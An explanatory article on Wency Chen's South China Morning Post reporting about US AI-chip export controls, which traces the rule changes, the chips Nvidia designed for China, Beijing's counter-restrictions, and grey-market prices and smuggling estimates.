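# Wency Chen's reporting on US chip export controls and Nvidia's sales to China

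## Wency Chen, the South China Morning Post and the US chip rules

Wency Chen is a technology journalist at the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. Chen writes about Chinese technology companies, and some of that reporting covers US export controls on AI chips. These rules ban the sale of certain chips to China or require the seller to get a licence from the US government before each sale. They most affect Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use. The US government has changed the limits several times since 2022, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed new chips to fall just under them.

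The US rules are still changing. China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) describes the rules in early November 2026 as a ban on Nvidia's newest products, with conditional sales of an older one, the H200. Two weeks later, Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* that new US rules will also curb Chinese firms' use of data centres abroad. Readers of an article on this subject need to know which rule applied on the day and which chip the reporter meant.

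### Chen's reporting

Before SCMP, Chen worked for KrASIA, a news site about Asian technology and start-ups. Its author page, *Wency Chen*, describes Chen as a Beijing-based reporter covering technology in and beyond Greater China. An early version of the page shows that Chen had been writing for KrASIA since at least autumn 2019, when Chen covered a report that third-quarter shipments at the phone maker Huawei had grown 66%. By about the end of 2020, Chen was already covering chips and the US-China dispute. KrASIA's list of Chen's articles from that time includes stories on the blocked US ban on TikTok and a new manufacturing process at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Chen also wrote about video streaming and customer-service bots, and moved to SCMP sometime between then and May 2025.

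That month Chen, writing alone from Shanghai, reported in *Tech war* on new US guidance about Huawei's Ascend AI chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's products. (SCMP puts "Tech war" in front of many headlines, so several articles below share the label.) The guidance dates from 13 May 2025, according to a Hoover Institution reading list. Chen wrote that the US Commerce Department now treated the use of Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" as a violation of US export controls. The department announced this while scrapping a Biden-era rule that had sorted countries into tiers of access to American AI chips.

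In the article, Chen cited the department's announcement and a public remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Huawei was "one of the most formidable technology companies in the world". She also cited unnamed analysts who thought the guidance would force companies everywhere to choose between Chinese and American hardware. Huawei did not immediately respond. Chen noted that Huawei says little about its chips and that public knowledge of them comes from outsiders who take them apart.

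Two details in the reporting need correcting. Chen's account matches the first, stronger version of the Commerce Department's announcement, but the department soon dropped the phrase "anywhere in the world" and warned instead of the risks of using such chips. Chen also credited Huawei with chips that "rival Nvidia's in performance", which looks generous. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, performs 60% as well as the H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022.

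Chen also covers subjects other than semiconductors for SCMP. In April 2026, Chen shared bylines on stories about a record fine for seven e-commerce and food-delivery platforms and about Beijing's order blocking Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus. Both stories appear in South China Morning Post's *Coco Feng*, the article feed of a colleague who worked on them.

Other reporters wrote much of the South China Morning Post's chip coverage, so an SCMP headline about Nvidia is weak evidence that Chen wrote the story. Pan and Qu's *Tech war* reported the first US restrictions on Nvidia's AI chips in 2022. Another *Tech war* article, by Pan, covered Huawei's attempt to fill the gap that Nvidia left in China, and Shen's *US chip curbs are scaring venture capital firms from Chinese AI start-ups* covered investors' worries over computing power. He Huifeng's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang meets Shanghai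 mayor* reported on Huang's visit to Shanghai in April 2025, days after new US curbs. Hannah Wang wrote the August 2025 story on Beijing's security questions about an Nvidia chip, and Feng alone wrote a piece on Nvidia and Huawei in April 2026.

### An owner that buys Nvidia chips

Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, and the paper discloses this in articles about the company, including one of 19 August 2025 in Hannah Wang's article feed. Alibaba runs online marketplaces and a large cloud business, develops its own AI models, and buys Nvidia chips in large numbers. In April 2025 The Financial Express reported that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were among the firms that had increased their orders for the H20, the chip Nvidia was then making for China.

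The export rules that SCMP reporters cover directly affect the costs of the paper's owner, Alibaba. In November 2023 Alibaba dropped a plan to spin off its cloud unit and blamed the US controls, as Fortune (2024) reported. Two years later it was training models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

Stories saying that the controls hurt ordinary businesses, or that they fail and only speed up Chinese chipmaking, would suit Alibaba. Flattering coverage of domestic alternatives might suit it too, because it designs AI chips itself. This is not evidence that the company has shaped any particular article, but it does affect how much weight an unsupported claim can carry. If Chen cites a published rule, Alibaba's ownership of the newspaper hardly matters, because a reader can look the rule up. Readers can't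 check a prediction from unnamed analysts that way, so it makes sense to look for a source with different interests.

When Alibaba bought the paper, Joseph Tsai, then Alibaba's executive vice-chairman, promised readers that editors in the newsroom, not the boardroom, would make the daily editorial decisions. The encyclopedia entry *South China Morning Post* records a more combative answer to concerns about independence. Tsai said that the fear of interference "reflects a bias of its own", that western news organisations look at China "through a very particular lens", and that the world needs a plurality of views on the country. Both statements come from the owner, and the second is slightly at odds with the first because it gives Alibaba a view about what China coverage the world is missing.

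### Why developers need these chips, and fast links between them

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that engineers first designed to draw 3D scenes in video games, which requires doing the same simple calculation for many points at once. Similarly, modern AI models spend most of their running time multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can calculate the entries of the result at the same time. A GPU suits this work far better than an ordinary processor because it has thousands of simpler arithmetic units instead of a few fast, versatile cores.

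Developers use GPUs for training, which means building a model from data, and for inference, which means running the finished model for users. People in the field use "compute" to mean the computing power available for either task.

In 2023 a Chinese entrepreneur, who asked for anonymity, told the South China Morning Post that China had no card as strong as Nvidia's A100 but could "pull together less powerful [GPU] cards to win with quantity". How well that works depends on interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which the cards can exchange data.

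A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, fills 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the larger version of the A100 holds 80. Training needs more memory because the software stores several other values for each parameter. A common set-up uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes in total, so the model has to be spread over at least 14 such chips. The chips must pass results to one another at every step of training. Moving 120 gigabytes takes 0.2 seconds at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and 0.3 seconds at 400 GB/s, and a training run repeats such exchanges many times. Engineers can offset part of the delay by letting the chips calculate while data is in transit, but the expensive processors sit idle for the rest of it.

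A government that wants to limit AI training can therefore restrict chips' computing speed or the speed of the connections between them, and the United States has tried both.

### 2022: two tests, both of which a chip had to meet

Washington began in August 2022 with letters to the manufacturers. As Pan and Qu reported, Nvidia could no longer sell its A100 and H100 to China, nor its competitor AMD the MI250. In October the Commerce Department turned this into a general rule. The rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions together:

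- a total data transfer rate to other chips of 600 GB/s or more;
- a processing score of 4,800 or more, where the score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Multiplying by it prevents a manufacturer from changing the score by choosing a different number format. The A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 624 × 8 = 4,992. It performs half as many on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same score, since 312 × 16 = 4,992. Nvidia also publishes figures twice as high, which assume that the chip can skip many of the zeros in the tables, but those figures do not count. With links of 600 GB/s, the A100 met both conditions.

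The restrictions applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia had to avoid just one. It kept the A100's arithmetic speed, cut the speed of its links to other chips to 400 GB/s, and sold the result in China as the A800. It made the H800 from the H100 in the same way, cutting the link speed from 900 GB/s to 400. Fortune (2023) called this "a clever tweak". Chinese customers got the full 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic speed of the restricted chips, but communication between chips was slower.

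### 2023: no link test, and a new measure

In October 2023 the department dropped the condition on links. It kept the processing score, under the name total processing performance, and added a second measure, performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

The density limit was meant to close a loophole. The H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 on about 814 square millimetres. If the only limit were a score of 4,800, a manufacturer could make a chip a quarter of that size, scoring 3,958, and sell four to each customer. But the smaller chip would have the same density as the H100, about 19.4, so the rule would still cover it.

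The rule has two tiers. A data-centre chip is in the upper tier if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or if its performance is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. It is in the lower tier if its performance is at least 2,400 and its density is at least 1.6, or if its performance is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 3.2. Exporters of lower-tier chips could use a lighter notification procedure.

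The A800 and H800 now failed on the first number alone. Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. This gives it a score of 2,368 (296 × 8), 32 points below the limit of 2,400. Its density is about 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814), below the limit of 3.2. Nvidia kept the density low by using a piece of silicon as large as the H100's with only 15% of its processing speed.

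| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Total processing performance | Links (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 600 | covered | covered |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 400 | not covered | covered |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 900 | covered | covered |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 400 | not covered | covered |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 900 | not covered | not covered |

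The Council on Foreign Relations independently puts the H200 at more than six times the H20's processing power, which supports the H20's place in the table. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, and the H100's 15,832 divided by the H20's 2,368 is 6.7.

The 2023 rule no longer limited link bandwidth, so Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 GB/s of the H100 (see the links column), more than twice the speed of the chips it replaced.

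### 2025: the bandwidth test

The H20 also had high memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its own memory. This matters most in inference. A language model writes its answer in pieces of roughly a word, and for each piece the chip has to read through the model's parameters again. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes per second and the H100 about 3,350. If the parameters fill 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read them 57 times a second and the H100 48 times. The H20 could therefore write faster for a single user, despite having less processing power. With many users at once, processing power becomes the bottleneck and the H100 is faster, but a limit on processing power alone had plainly failed to account for memory bandwidth.

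In April 2025 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argued that H20 exports were already illegal under a different provision, which restricts sales for supercomputers in China. US rules define a supercomputer partly by whether it can perform 200,000 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. One H20 can perform about 44 trillion, so about 4,550 of them would be enough, and a large AI data centre can hold many more.

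The government had by then acted on a similar concern. It told Nvidia on 9 April that the H20 needed a licence for China, and on 14 April that this requirement would apply indefinitely, according to Verdict, a business news site. It cited the risk that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". The Institute for Progress took this as official confirmation that the exports broke the rules, but the government had cited only a risk and had not found that anyone had broken the law.

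The new requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia's disclosure did not give the thresholds, but the widely reported limits were 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for interconnect and 1,700 GB/s for the two together. By those figures, the H20's interconnect bandwidth of 900 GB/s was within its limit, but its memory bandwidth was nearly three times the limit, too high to fix with the kind of small adjustment that had produced the A800.

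## Nvidia's sales to China in rules, filings and official statements

Since October 2023 the US government has twice cut off the chips Nvidia made for China and twice reopened sales. Since July 2025 the Chinese government has added limits of its own. Chen's traceable articles cover only two events in this history: the May 2025 guidance on Huawei's chips, which came between the H20 restriction and its reversal, and a May 2026 meeting between the head of AMD and a Chinese vice-premier. No known article by Chen covers the October 2023 ban, the payments Nvidia agreed to make to the US government or the H200 decision. For those, the best evidence is what the two governments and Nvidia put on record.

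### October 2023: the A800 and H800

On 17 October 2023, the day the Commerce Department announced the new rules, Nvidia told investors which products they covered. Wccftech's *US Government Restricts Exports of NVIDIA's China-Exclusive H800 & A800 AI GPUs* reproduces the filing, which lists the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090, a gaming card. The licence requirement also applied to other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

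The rules were due to start on 17 November, but on 24 October Nvidia disclosed that the government had put them into force immediately for the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S, as Fortune (2023) reported. The early start did not apply to the L40 and the RTX 4090 because it covered only data-centre chips with a processing score of 4,800 or more.

Losing those three weeks hurt Nvidia, which had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some of the next year's before the deadline, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune. About $5 billion of orders were at risk. Nvidia told investors it expected no meaningful near-term effect because demand elsewhere was so strong. That proved right for the company as a whole, but China's share of its data-centre revenue fell to a mid-single-digit percentage in the quarter to January 2024.

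Chen's colleagues wrote the SCMP stories on this. Deng covered the rush to buy in *Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Nvidia's AI chips*. Pan learned from a distributor that Nvidia had already developed a new server and two new GPUs for China, including the H20.

### April 2025: what the H20 restriction cost

The H20 sold well until the US government required a licence for it in April 2025. Analysts had estimated that Nvidia shipped $12 billion worth in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune also reported that customers with billing addresses in China supplied 13% of Nvidia's revenue, down from 17% the year before. That share fell because Nvidia's sales elsewhere grew faster than its China revenue, which rose by two-thirds, from $10.3 billion to $17.1 billion.

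Nvidia warned that the licence requirement would lead to an accounting charge of up to $5.5 billion. The charge was for H20s it had in stock and parts it had promised to buy but no longer expected to sell. It did not include lost sales. The final charge was lower, at $4.5 billion, because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials.

The sales figures came six weeks later. Asia Times reported that Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to 27 April, before the requirement took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. The total of $7.1 billion is more than half of the estimate for all of 2024. Chinese customers had evidently been buying ahead of an expected restriction. Nvidia estimated the lost H20 revenue for the following quarter at about $8 billion.

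Secondary accounts can get these facts wrong. Crouse's *Huang 'Disappointed' as Chinese Government Restricts Use of Nvidia AI Chips* dates the restriction to May and the $2.5 billion shortfall to the second quarter. Nvidia reported that it received the notice in April and that the shortfall came in the first quarter of its financial year.

The restriction was officially about supercomputers, but Asia Times describes it as part of Washington's response to China's retaliation against US tariffs. Both explanations could be true, but the second makes later events easier to understand.

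### July and August 2025: the reversal and the 15% payment

US and Chinese officials met in London on 9 June and agreed to ease the trade dispute, with China relaxing its controls on exports of niche metals and the United States again allowing sales of chip-design software and aircraft-engine parts. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of H20 licences. Jensen Huang told reporters in Beijing on 16 July that he expected the licences "very shortly" and that Nvidia had no new orders yet, according to Caixin's *Nvidia Will Soon Be Allowed to Resume Sales of AI Chips* (2025).

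The licence requirement stayed in place. The US government had only decided to start granting licences, so it could refuse them again without writing a new rule.

American officials' explanations of the decision also did not help Nvidia in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. According to Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*, such remarks spread on Chinese social media, where readers took them as an admission that the United States was selling a downgraded product to hold Huawei back. In *Back to the Future*, Rhodium Group argued that this plan fundamentally conflicted with Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

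In August President Trump said that Nvidia would pay the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon presented the arrangement as a model for other companies. On Nvidia's earnings call that month, finance chief Colette Kress said the government had voiced an "expectation" of 15% but "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement", as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia also warned in a filing that such a payment could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay.

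Its lawyers had reason to worry because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the main export control law forbids charging a fee for a licence application.

Kress said that Nvidia could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political tensions eased, but it sold about $50 million. Even if all of those chips had gone to China and the payment had applied, the government's share would have been about $7.5 million. Nvidia's estimate was far too optimistic, as was the SCMP story that The Star republished in July as *Nvidia, AMD to win market share in China* (2025).

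### Beijing's own restrictions

Licences did not bring sales back because the Chinese government had started discouraging purchases. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, hidden features that would let an outsider track or disable the chip. In a commentary, the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, asked how anyone could trust the company (Lim, 2025, *China can buy Nvidia H20 chips again*).

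The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips. Lawmakers had proposed such tracking, but this did not show that the H20 contained it, and Nvidia denied that it did. Huang told reporters in Taiwan in August that the questions had surprised him, according to Hannah Wang's report in the South China Morning Post. He also said the US government would decide whether Nvidia could offer China a new product.

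Nvidia already had one such product, the RTX Pro 6000D. Its reported memory bandwidth was 1,398 GB/s, just under the US limit of 1,400 GB/s. In September the Chinese regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering it. Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*, interpreted the order as a push for home-grown AI chips. Investors seem to have agreed, since Chinese technology shares rose that day while Nvidia's fell. Huang said he was disappointed. Reports later described a similar move against the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that Nvidia had also weakened for China.

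Beijing's restrictions have three plausible motives, which are hard to separate. Beijing officially cited security for the H20, but it published no technical findings and gave no comparable public explanation for the other two products. Bargaining fits some of the timing. On 15 September, while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law. Protection of local chipmakers explains the most, because it accounts for restrictions that continued after Washington relented.

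### The H200 and the 25% payment

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the far weaker H20. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed banned, as Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia says restarting production of China-bound chips* (2026) noted.

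This time the government wrote the terms down. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider licences case by case for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 stands at 15,832 and 4,800. The main conditions were:

- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.
- The total processing power of a product shipped to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers.
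- The seller must certify that the exports will not cause a shortage in the United States.

The testing condition also solved the legal problem with the payment. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so those bound for China now had to enter the United States first, and a proclamation that same week put a 25% tariff on such imports. Formally, the government was taxing an import, which the Constitution allows.

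Statements about what followed seem to contradict one another. In March Huang said "We've been licensed for many customers in China for H200" and that Nvidia had purchase orders and was restarting production, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). The next day the South China Morning Post reported, in a headline on its *Nvidia* topic page, that China was allowing sales. Yet on 22 April Lutnick testified to the Senate that China had bought no H200s "as of today", according to an article by Khushboo Razdan listed in the newspaper's *Nvidia* feed.

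Huang and Lutnick were most likely counting different things. A sale needs a US licence, a customer's order, a finished chip and Chinese permission to import it. Huang had the first two, while Lutnick was talking about completed purchases. In July a US official still described H200 shipments as trivial, and the first deliveries came in August.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports to the mainland. If the number is right, the stockpile has the processing power of about four million H20s and would fill the quotas of eight customers under the cap of 75,000 chips each that US officials were considering in March. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any chips that reached it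 legally had already cleared the American controls and were held up only by Beijing.

### Chen on AMD and the May 2026 thaw

Chen's one traceable article on the chip trade in this period, written with Minxiao Chang and Eunice Xu, appeared on 19 May 2026. The South China Morning Post lists it in its *Semiconductors* feed. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had met Vice-Premier He Lifeng the day before, a few days after Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping in Beijing.

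The story's official source was a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. According to the report, He repeated that Beijing welcomed foreign investment. Su praised the results of the summit. Chen and the co-authors added, attributing the view to analysts, that the meeting signalled a possible loosening of US export policy that could reopen sales of high-end chips, including AI chips, to selected Chinese firms.

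The article reads a lot into a polite remark about investment. He Lifeng doesn't set American export policy, although as China's chief trade negotiator he would know what the two sides had discussed. The article also opens by presenting Washington as the obstacle. By then Washington had been licensing H200s for at least two months, and Lutnick had told the Senate that China had bought none. AMD had also reported selling about $390 million of its MI308, a restricted AI chip, to China in the last quarter of 2025. Readers who wanted to know when Chinese companies would get more American chips needed information about Beijing's import approvals at least as much as about US policy.

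Chen's articles frame the subject differently. The May 2025 piece on Huawei presents the controls as American policy with worldwide reach, and the AMD piece presents them as something the two governments might bargain over. In April 2026 Chen and Vincent Chow described technological self-reliance as a top priority for Beijing "amid US efforts to block its access" to advanced chips, which presents self-reliance as a response to American pressure. None of the three articles leads with the possibility that Beijing was keeping Nvidia out to protect its own chipmakers, although by May 2026 that explanation had the strongest evidence.

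### Billing addresses and chips in use

The financial figures in Nvidia's filings are reliable because US law punishes companies that mislead investors, but the filings are much less useful for working out how many chips Chinese developers have.

In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China, yet its revenue from China was $2.8 billion. Some of this came from other products, such as gaming cards. Nvidia also assigns revenue to countries by billing address, and a company can pay from one country for chips it installs in another. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, but Kress said that over 99% of the data-centre computing revenue billed there came from customers based in the United States.

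The Hong Kong stockpile causes the opposite problem, because Nvidia reports China and Hong Kong as one region and so could book revenue for chips that no developer on the mainland has used.

Nvidia's sales figures for China may not include smuggled chips. A *New York Times* investigation, published in The Straits Times as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), traced nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips to data centres in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 3,200 chips. Nvidia said it had followed the rules and would strengthen its tracking.

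Huang's public remarks also need careful reading. In October 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. He was talking about new sales of advanced AI chips, and Chinese companies were still using chips they had bought in earlier years. Huang was also trying to persuade Washington to relax the controls, so he had a reason to stress how much business Nvidia had lost because of them.

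### November 2026: third countries and remote access

An export licence requirement applies when a chip crosses a border, so the rules described so far did little to stop a Chinese company from renting computing power in Malaysia. In November 2026 the US government moved to restrict such rentals.

On 12 November The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies were hurrying to secure Nvidia computing capacity because they feared that a spy scandal would lead Washington to restrict their remote use of advanced chips. Huang's sudden departure days later added to the uncertainty. The Star's *Jensen Huang's departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) linked his departure to a possible tightening of US policy, while Congress was debating a major defence bill.

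Huang was back by 25 November, but his return did not stop the new rules, which limit Chinese access to both advanced chips and data centres abroad. Kok and colleagues reported that Tencent and Alibaba had warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, though both companies have an interest in stressing the damage. A limit on rented computing could hurt them more than another ban on chip sales, since Beijing was already holding back most of the H200s they might have bought. Nvidia also has more to lose. The Star's *Jensen Huang's return steadies Nvidia* (2026) described congressional investigations and export-control concerns weighing on its business in both Southeast Asia and China.

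## Chinese developers' access to chips in interviews and industry accounts

Reporters rely on people who buy, sell and use the chips to learn what Chinese start-ups paid for servers and how long they waited, because export rules and Nvidia's filings don't record this. Most of these people ask for anonymity because the trade is politically sensitive and some of it is illegal. Chen's traceable articles mostly draw on investors, analysts and company executives, so the best figures on prices and inventories come from other reporters.

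### Whom Chen quotes

Chen wrote most directly about alternatives to Nvidia on 20 September 2025, in an article with Ann Cao that appears in the South China Morning Post's *HiSilicon* (2026) feed. Huawei had just published a three-year plan for its Ascend AI chips. Kevin Xu, founder of the US investment firm Interconnected Capital, told the reporters that Huawei "can match Nvidia's multi-year road map". Xu spoke on the record, but investors can profit when a company or sector they discuss becomes more popular. His remark also concerns a plan, and Huawei can announce chips as many years ahead as Nvidia does without making chips as good.

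In May 2026 Chen interviewed Li Guodong, chief architect of ArkClaw, a ByteDance cloud service for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Li said that agents accounted for a single-digit but growing percentage of token use, according to the article in the South China Morning Post's *AI* (2026) feed. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and each one takes computing time. Chen reported that ByteDance's cloud unit was betting on cheaper tokens and more efficient inference. Li had a service to sell and little reason to discuss shortages in front of customers. ByteDance would want cheaper inference even if it could buy any chip, so its strategy is weak evidence of how much the controls have affected it.

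Two other articles by Chen cover hardware that gets less attention than GPUs. One, in the South China Morning Post's *Advanced Micro Devices* (2026) feed, reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, claims ordinary processors are again indispensable to AI. Tan, whose company sells them, told investors that this "isn't just our wishful thinking". The other follows Nvidia's deal with the American fibre maker Corning and describes how AI data centres depend on China for a large share of their optical parts.

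### Prices

In May 2024, the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia cuts prices on AI chips for China amid heated domestic competition* cited unnamed sources who said distributors were selling the H20 for around 100,000 yuan ($13,805) a card and Huawei's Ascend 910B for more than 120,000 yuan. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected close to a million H20s to reach China in the second half of the year. That was probably somewhat high, since analysts later estimated $12 billion in sales for all of 2024, or about 870,000 cards at the distributors' price.

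By January 2026 buyers were considering illegal imports. Three people cited by the South China Morning Post said Chinese customs officers were holding H200s at the border, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. Gizmochina put the black-market price of an eight-chip H200 server at about 2.3 million yuan, around 50% above the official price.

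Later in 2026, even servers with old chips became expensive. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* cites Financial Times figures showing that servers with the A100, a chip from 2020, had roughly tripled in price since late 2025, and that servers with the much newer B300 had doubled in six months. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* gives a slightly lower B300 price, nearly $1 million, and also attributes the rise to a crackdown on smuggling.

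| Date | Server | Price in yuan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | H20, eight cards | 1.1–1.3 million | South China Morning Post |
| May 2024 | Huawei 910B, eight cards | 1.3–1.5 million | South China Morning Post |
| January 2026 | H200, eight chips, black market | about 2.3 million | Gizmochina |
| 2026 | A100 | up to 600,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| 2026 | B300, black market | more than 8 million | Tom's Hardware |

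Sellers gain from talk of rising prices, and nobody publishes invoices for smuggled goods, so these numbers are rough. But they do explain why buyers took the risk. By the US processing score, eight H20s add up to 18,944 points and eight H200s to 126,656. At the prices above, the legal H20 server cost about 63 yuan per point in 2024 and the smuggled H200 server about 18 in 2026. Even with the 50% mark-up, the H200 offered more than three times as much processing power for the money. (The gap is smaller for inference, where the H20's fast memory helps.)

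### What shortages did to developers

Training chips were scarce for most companies, but apparently not for the largest ones. According to a Chinese commentary in ChinaTalk's *H200s Sale*, 99% of Chinese AI companies had been limited to H20s or domestic chips over the previous two years, while the leading developers trained on advanced chips through cloud providers. The 99% looks like a figure of speech, but the division is plausible, since a small company can't easily pay millions of yuan for a server or negotiate for a large cluster.

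The chip shortage also affected inference. In May 2025 a Tencent executive said that China's lack of advanced chips was hindering the adoption of AI models, according to a headline on the South China Morning Post's *Start-ups* (2025) page. The same week, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. Lau had shareholders to reassure, but both statements could be true, since a company can keep its best chips for training and then run short when it has to serve millions of users.

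The best-known report of a delayed model concerns DeepSeek. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, from unnamed sources, that the company had tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept Huawei's for inference, and missed a planned May release. The attempt to substitute a domestic chip caused the delay, and both the US rules and Chinese officials' encouragement to use Huawei's products contributed to it.

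The reason orders moved to Chinese chipmakers is less clear. Over the six months to May 2024, Reuters found five state or state-affiliated buyers interested in the H20 and more than a dozen interested in Huawei's 910B. Reuters searched only public procurement records, and state buyers have political reasons to choose Huawei.

Accounts from 2025 disagree about how much Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips. A China Daily article, republished as Asia News Network's *Demand for Nvidia's H20 chip lacklustre in China* (2025), cited industry sources who described tepid demand and an opening for Chinese chip designers. China Daily is a state newspaper, and reports of weak demand suited a government that was discouraging purchases. The Standard's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* cited four people with knowledge of procurement talks, who said that Alibaba,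 ByteDance and others still wanted the chips and were asking for reassurance that Nvidia was processing their H20 orders. Lim attributes the preference for Nvidia to its better hardware, software and networking, and to reluctance to depend on Huawei, which competes with some of these companies. The Standard's account seems more credible, because companies have little reason to feign interest in buying something their government opposes.

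### Stockpiles

Chinese companies stockpiled chips from the start of the US export controls. In 2022, industry insiders expected a rush for Nvidia chips before the first ban took full effect, and the carmaker Xpeng said it had years of reserves, according to the South China Morning Post. Pan and Qu warned at the time that companies without enough stock would have to use less efficient chips. Another rush came before Donald Trump's second term. The South China Morning Post's *China rushes to stockpile US microchips, Chinese supercomputer a world-beater* reports a 60% surge in imports, though the figure covers American microchips of all kinds.

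In March 2025 the server maker H3C appeared to be running low on Nvidia's H20 chips. Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* describes a notice telling clients that H3C's inventory was nearly gone and that new shipments should arrive by mid-April. H3C denied issuing the notice after the story ran. The company might have exaggerated the shortage to hurry its customers, or it might have disowned a real notice because it embarrassed its supplier.

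The Information reported in April 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. Nvidia's figures for H20 sales, orders it could not ship and expected lost revenue in the two quarters to July total $15.1 billion, close to the reported orders. Buyers received only $4.6 billion worth, less than a third of what they seem to have wanted. At the 2024 distributors' price, that would buy about 333,000 H20s, with the combined processing power of roughly 50,000 H100s. Companies could not replenish this large reserve once sales stopped.

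### The grey market

Grey-market dealers resell chips outside the maker's authorised channels, including some that the United States bars from export to China. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. By that estimate, smuggled chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's training capacity.

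Investigators have documented far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group that studies illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' average price of about $30,000 per chip, those shipments would contain about 450 chips. The New York Times investigation described in the previous section traced servers that would hold about 3,200 chips.

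The documented cases total about 3,700 chips, under 3% of the central estimate of 140,000 for 2024 alone. In December 2025 US prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, which could more than double that total. Documented cases are a minimum because smugglers hide what they do, while the estimate depends on assumptions about how much goes undetected. The width of the range, from a tenth to a half, is probably its most informative feature, because smuggling would be a minor problem at the low end but would undo much of the policy at the high end.

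Prices doubled or tripled in 2026 amid a crackdown on smuggling, which suggests that the grey market had supplied more than a trivial share of chips. But Chinese customs was blocking legal H200s in the same period, so the crackdown can't account for the whole increase.

### Computing abroad

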